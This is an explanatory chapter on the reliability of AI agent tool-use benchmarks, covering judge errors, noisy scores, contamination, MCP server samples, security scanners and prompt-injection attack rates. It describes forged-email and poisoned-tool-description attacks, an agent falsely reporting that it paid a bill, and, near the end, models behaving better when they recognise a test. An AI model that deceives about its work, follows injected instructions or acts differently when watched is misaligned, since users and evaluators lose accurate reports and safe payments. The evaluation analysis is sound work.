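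## How far can benchmarks of tool use be trusted?

The bank's payment limits hold whether or not anyone has tested the model, but the only way to estimate how often the assistant pays the right bill, or falls for a forged one, is to run it many times and judge each run. The score depends on the choice of tasks and on who or what judges the runs, as well as on the agent.

### Ways of testing an agent

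| Method | What it can show | What it can miss in the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Match the call with a reference | Whether the model wrote the expected tool name and arguments | A correct payment that the reference answer didn't anticipate |
| Check the final state | Whether the bank's records end up as they should | The assistant never compared the account with the approved list |
| Ask a model to judge | Whether the report to the user is clear and complete | The assistant falsely says it has paid, and the judge believes it |
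| Emulate the tools with a model | How the agent behaves in situations that are dangerous or expensive to set up | Faults that only the bank's real software has |
| Use real servers | Whether the agent copes with real data, errors and limits | Harm that would be too risky to allow in a test |

A tester who emulates the tools or connects real servers still needs a way to judge whether the agent succeeded. BFCL compares the agent's calls with expected calls in its single-request tasks, while τ-bench and AgentDojo check the final state of the environment.

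ToolEmu, a research system from 2023, uses a language model to emulate tools. The tester describes a situation and a tool, such as a bank's payment tool, and whenever the agent calls the tool, the emulator writes a plausible reply, such as "payment held for review". Testers can try rare and dangerous cases with little effort because they don't have to build the bank's software. But an emulator can contradict itself, for instance by reporting a balance that ignores an earlier payment. The test also relies on another model to judge how much harm the agent did. A failure in an emulated test is worth reproducing with real software, but a clean result is weaker evidence because the emulator may never have produced the reply that would have led the agent to do harm.

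*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary software to imitate 35 services, including Gmail, Slack and Stripe, with 809 tools in all. The same calls always produce the same results, which isn't guaranteed with real servers. Code checks the final state, and model judges check the changes to the database, the agent's last message and whether the agent followed its instructions. A run passes only if it satisfies every check that applies to its task. Human reviewers agreed with the model judges in 92–100% of the cases they audited, depending on the type of check.

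Their results show how much checking only the outcome can miss. Some tasks came with extra instructions about how to work, such as verifying something before acting. In 30.6% of the failed attempts at these tasks, the agent reached the right final state and gave an acceptable answer but broke an instruction. The invoice assistant could fail this way by paying the right account without checking it first.

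Other tasks depended on information that only the user had. Agents ended 29.5% of their attempts at these tasks without getting any reply from the user. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, compared with 50.5% of the rest. BFCL can't measure this, because its scripted users don't answer questions.

A simulated user can also make mistakes, and an agent may fail a conversation because of them. Reviewers found that the simulated user in MultiVerse broke its guidelines in 3 of 100 conversations. Yang and colleagues cite higher error rates for τ²-bench, where the simulated user inherited from τ-bench made errors in 40–47% of conversations and the one in the newer telephone-support tasks made errors in 16%.

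### Two benchmarks with real MCP servers

*MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) connected agents to real servers for services such as Google Maps, GitHub and Yahoo Finance. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) used more servers and more than four times as many tasks.

| | MCP-Universe | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 231 | 1,000 |
| Servers | 11 | 36 |
| Tools | 133 | 220 |
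| Tools offered for each task | Those of the relevant servers, or 94 in an extra test | 6–37, of which the task needs 2–8 |
| Scoring | 84 checking programs | A model judge with a list of facts |

Of the 84 programs that grade answers in MCP-Universe, 4 check the format, 32 compare the answer with a fixed one, and 48 look up the current answer during the test. A task might ask for the price of a flight, which changes daily and which a model judge wouldn't know. Luo and colleagues replaced any task that models could easily do without the servers, or could solve consistently within five tries. The low scores therefore partly result from how they chose the tasks.

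They also tested the effect of distractors, tools that the task doesn't need. With seven servers and 94 tools connected, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate on map tasks fell from 22.2% to 11.1%, and GPT-4.1's on browser tasks fell from 23.1% to 15.4%. These drops amount to five tasks out of 45 and three out of 39, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

MCP-Atlas includes distractor tools in its main test. On average, a task needs 4.1 tools and offers 11.1 others, many with similar purposes. The prompt names no server or tool, and 98.6% of tasks need tools from at least two servers. A judge checks the agent's final answer against a list of facts, 4.7 per task on average, and scores each fact 1, 0.5 or 0. The agent passes a task if its mean score is at least 0.75, whichever tools it used.

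Suppose an MCP-Atlas task requires an agent to report whom the user last paid, how much, when, and to which account. An agent that gets only the account number wrong scores 3/4 and passes. It would still pass if it also forwarded the user's invoices to a stranger, because the judge grades only the final answer. MCP-Atlas is a reasonable test of finding and combining information with tools, but a high score isn't evidence of safety.

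In 2025 GPT-5 led MCP-Universe with 43.7%, ahead of Grok 4 with 33.3%. On an early MCP-Atlas list from Scale AI, the company that runs the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 62.3% and GPT-5 had 44.5%. The current MCP-Atlas leaderboard has Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%, each with a margin of error of about two points. Two Chinese models, Qwen3.8 and GLM 5.3, score 84.5% and 84.2%. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon aren't listed, although they appear on Scale AI's leaderboards for other benchmarks.

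Some of that rise came from changes to the benchmark. In April 2026, Scale AI changed the judge, began retrying calls after temporary tool errors, and replaced a limit of 20 turns with a limit of 100 tool calls. Under the new rules, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 69.8%, up from 62.3%. This 7.5-point difference is larger than the gap between first and eleventh place on the current list.

A model can also do well because it was trained on the benchmark's tasks. Half of the MCP-Atlas tasks are public and half are private so that testers can check for this. GPT-5.4 scored 75.4% on the public half and 70.6% overall, which implies 65.8% on the private half. This gap alone doesn't show that the model had seen the public tasks, because the public half may be easier for some models. o3-pro has a similar gap (48.8% against an implied 40.2%) even though OpenAI released it before the tasks were public, and Kimi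 K2.5 has almost no gap.

Scale AI's stated rule is to list a model only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. It can't be applying that rule literally to MCP-Atlas, because the leaderboard lists ten Anthropic models.

Even a clean score is a poor guide to performance on different tasks. Kimi K3 scores 82.3% on MCP-Atlas but at most 52.4% on MultiVerse, whose task writers had to come up with tasks that a strong model failed.

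### How often is the verdict wrong?

For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, three experts reviewed 496 runs from four benchmarks, including the 200 BFCL tasks mentioned earlier. They judged each run from the request, the tool calls, the results and the final answer, then compared their verdict with the official one. They disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts, or 18.5%. Disagreement was highest on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks with MCP tools.

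| Benchmark | Scoring | Runs reviewed | Disputed verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (shopping) | Database and text checks | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | Model judge | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL | Call and state matching | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | Model judge | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

Code and model judges both made many mistakes, so replacing one with the other wouldn't solve the problem. The audit used only one model on each benchmark, and the judges' error rates could differ for models that fail in other ways.

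Scoring errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average. In τ²-bench, the official scoring wrongly failed eight runs and wrongly passed three, so correcting all 11 errors would raise the score by only five runs, or 4.5 points. All 11 errors still matter to a developer who wants to know which tasks an agent can do.

Two of the disputed τ²-bench verdicts show how grading by code goes wrong. In one, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the other upcoming flights would cost. The agent added $402 and $306 and answered $708. It failed the test because its answer didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. (The paper files this case under the shopping tasks, which seems to be a labelling error.) In the other, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without using the return tool. The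 agent passed because the database was unchanged, as the test required.

In the same way, a broken invoice assistant that never paid anyone would pass every test built on a forged invoice.

**Repeated runs.** The same researchers ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with one model and the same settings. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The judge writes new criteria for each task in every run, so the grading standard can change. The agent also redid the tasks each time, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

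Some arithmetic puts the spread in perspective. If each of the 95 tasks passed at random with probability 0.694, the standard deviation would be

√(0.694 × 0.306 / 95) ≈ 0.047,

or 4.7 points. The real scores varied slightly more than that. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 5.4 × √2 ≈ 7.6 points, so one agent would need to beat another by about 15 points in a single run each before chance became an unlikely explanation. Averaging many runs reduces this noise, but it doesn't correct a test that expects the wrong answer.

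MultiVerse's totals are less noisy, but individual results still vary. When Yang and colleagues repeated a task with the same model and runtime, the outcome changed in 21.7% of comparisons. The agents succeeded in 49.2% of attempts on average, but succeeded in all three runs only 32.9% of the time.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* also promotes its own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, in which code checks the facts first and a model judges only matters such as the clarity of the answer. The judge can't pass a run that has failed a factual check. Experts agreed with 401 of its 420 verdicts (95.5%), and the other 19 were all too strict. Its tasks differ from those of the four audited benchmarks, so its results can't be fairly compared with theirs. But checking the facts first makes sense for payments, because no judge should be able to pass a run that sent money to the wrong account.

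Explaining a failure is harder than detecting one. In an audit of 140 records for *ToolRobustBench* (2026), human reviewers agreed with the automatic scorer 89.5% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded, but only 81.4% of the time on what the main error was. Bandi and colleagues also used automatic diagnosis to attribute 63.3% of MCP-Atlas failures to problems such as stopping early or misreading results, and the rest to the tool calls themselves, so that split is best treated as approximate.

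### What a random sample of servers contains

Benchmarks with real servers include only servers that work, and researchers who study MCP often start from popular servers or repair broken ones. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) measured what this selection leaves out. On 22 August 2026, the official MCP registry listed 24,135 servers, of which 7,258 were active, ran on the user's own computer and came from npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. Afsar drew 400 of these 7,258 at random and tried to start each one once, without supplying credentials or repairing anything.

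| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started and answered | 195 | 48.8% |
| Didn't complete the opening handshake | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

In a hand-picked group, 16 of 24 servers started (66.7%). Afsar attributes the 17.9-point gap between this rate and the 48.8% to hand-picking, which is plausible, but chance could also explain it because the group was so small. The 48.8% is a lower bound on the share of servers that could run, since some might have started on a second try. The test also relied on the opening handshake that the July 2026 revision of MCP removed, so it would have counted a server that supported only the new revision as a failure, though there were probably few such servers by August.

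The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools, and none had a fatal schema error, such as a missing schema or an invalid type. This helps hosts that check calls automatically. The schemas may still describe their tools incorrectly, and an earlier section covered how often descriptions disagree with the code.

Safety annotations were much less complete. They were missing from 1,626 tools (58.8%), compared with 41.5% of tools in the hand-picked group. Each server had annotations on either all of its tools (72 servers) or none of them (122). A host that follows MCP's cautious defaults must treat every unannotated tool as possibly destructive, even one that only searches email.

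The sample was drawn only from locally run npm servers, which made up 30.7% of the registry in August, down from 35.1% in July. Another 49.7% of servers were available only over the internet. A bank would probably offer its server that way, so figures from this sample are weak evidence about the kind of server the invoice assistant would use for payments. Internet servers are also difficult to study because researchers can't repeat a test on one that has disappeared. Afsar cites an audit in which 41.6% of confirmed servers had disappeared within three days.

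### How much does BFCL repeat itself?

Afsar then compared the tools from the working servers with those in BFCL and in UltraTool, another benchmark. The software first counted exact copies of a tool's name and description. After removing them, it scored how similar each remaining pair of tools was in wording, with 1 meaning identical, and counted the tools that scored at least 0.70 with some other tool.

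| Collection | Tool definitions | Exact copies | Near-copies among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real MCP servers | 2,766 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| BFCL version 4 | 8,726 | 68.8% | 16.7% |
| UltraTool (English) | 14,084 | 85.6% | 0.3% |

Every near-copy on the real servers came from the same server as its match, as when one developer writes both `list_invoices` and `get_invoices`. In BFCL, nearly all the near-copies were in different tasks from their matches. UltraTool had hardly any near-copies, so invented tools don't have to be repetitive.

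BFCL's tasks can share tools and still be valid. For example, "Pay Northgate" and "Pay Northgate half now" test different things even if both use `send_payment`. But a model that misunderstands one tool may fail every task that contains it, so 1,000 tasks built on a few hundred tools provide less independent evidence than 1,000 unrelated tasks would. Practising on those tools may also raise a model's score more than practising on real ones would.

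The comparison has limits. It excludes BFCL's longer conversations, whose tool definitions are stored elsewhere, and it counts two tools that do the same job as different if their wording differs. BFCL also has only 1.8 distinct tools per task, compared with 14.2 per real server, so its near-copies were always more likely to be in different tasks.

### Can scanners find the dangerous servers?

Security companies offer scanners that examine MCP servers for malicious or careless code. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 different servers in a dataset called MCPZoo and got more than 37,000 running, using AI agents to repair many of them. Existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners often gave conflicting results.

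A scanner that flags nearly everything can't help a user choose a server. Even a fairly accurate one produces many false alarms when real problems are uncommon. Suppose 500 of 10,000 servers are dangerous, and a scanner flags 90% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. It raises 450 correct alerts and 950 false ones, so only 32% of its alerts are correct.

Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes a similar problem with AI reviewers. An agent built on Gemini reported 17,558 vulnerabilities in the code of about 19,000 servers, and a second pass with the same model kept just over 15,000. Trend Micro then gave a random 2,287 of these to an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, which accepted only 438 (19%) before people reviewed them. An unchecked count from one model is therefore a poor estimate of how many vulnerabilities exist.

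Scanners also miss real threats. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) presents a test set of 120 generated malicious servers covering 12 types of attack. The scanner mcp-scan flagged four of them, all with poisoned tool descriptions. Newer scanners may be better. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) introduces SCAN-MCP, whose developers checked 150 of its findings by hand and confirmed 124. That check measures false alarms but doesn't show how many dangerous servers the scanner misses.

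### Why attack rates from different studies don't compare

Suppose researchers send the invoice assistant a forged email 1,000 times. In 100 runs the software crashes before the model finishes. In 300 of the others, the model writes a call that would pay the thief. Approval prompts and payment limits stop 180 of those calls, and 120 payments go through. The researchers could honestly report any of these attack success rates:

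| Definition of success | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the harmful call | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| The same, leaving out crashed runs | 300 / 900 | 33% |
| The money left the account | 120 / 1,000 | 12% |

Published studies differ in the same way. Shaikh and Montaruli reported an overall rate of 22.9%, which falls to 2.8% if only confirmed leaks count. The earlier studies they mention measured whether the model wrote a matching call, and found rates of 72.8% (in MCPTox), 84.2% and nearly 100%. Some of those figures are also the highest result for any model, whereas 22.9% is an average over 18 models.

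A benchmark's mix of attacks can also affect how models rank. In 26 of the 45 scenarios that Shaikh and Montaruli used, the attacker's text was in a tool's description. The results for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1 showed that a study with most of its attacks in emails could rank the same models differently. Comparisons are safest within a single study that uses the same attacks and definition of success for every model.

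### What zero failures can show

A developer might run 300 tests of the invoice assistant, see no wrong payments and conclude that it never makes them. But if the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would still be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. In general, the highest rate that is consistent with zero failures in n independent trials, at 95% confidence, is the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

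| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Possible wrong payments in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The trials have to be independent. If the 300 tests are 30 tasks run ten times each, and each task nearly always gives the same result, the developer learns little more than 30 trials would show. The same issue applies to Afsar's schema result. If the 2,766 tools were independent, finding no errors would put the error rate below about 0.1%. But tools on one server share a developer and often the code that generates their schemas, so it is safer to count the 194 servers that offered tools, which gives an upper limit of 1.5% on the share of servers with errors.

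Scoring errors weaken the result further. If the scorer misses half of all wrong payments, zero recorded failures in 300 trials is consistent with a true rate of 2%. Models also often identify the setting as a likely test, and may behave better in it than they would with a real bank account.

This arithmetic holds only if future cases resemble the tests, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts. Suppose there are 10,000 possible versions of a forged email, and exactly one always fools the assistant. A tester who picks 300 versions at random has a 97% chance of missing it, and would be right to conclude that the average success rate is below 1%. But an attacker who finds that version can send it to every user and fool the assistant every time.
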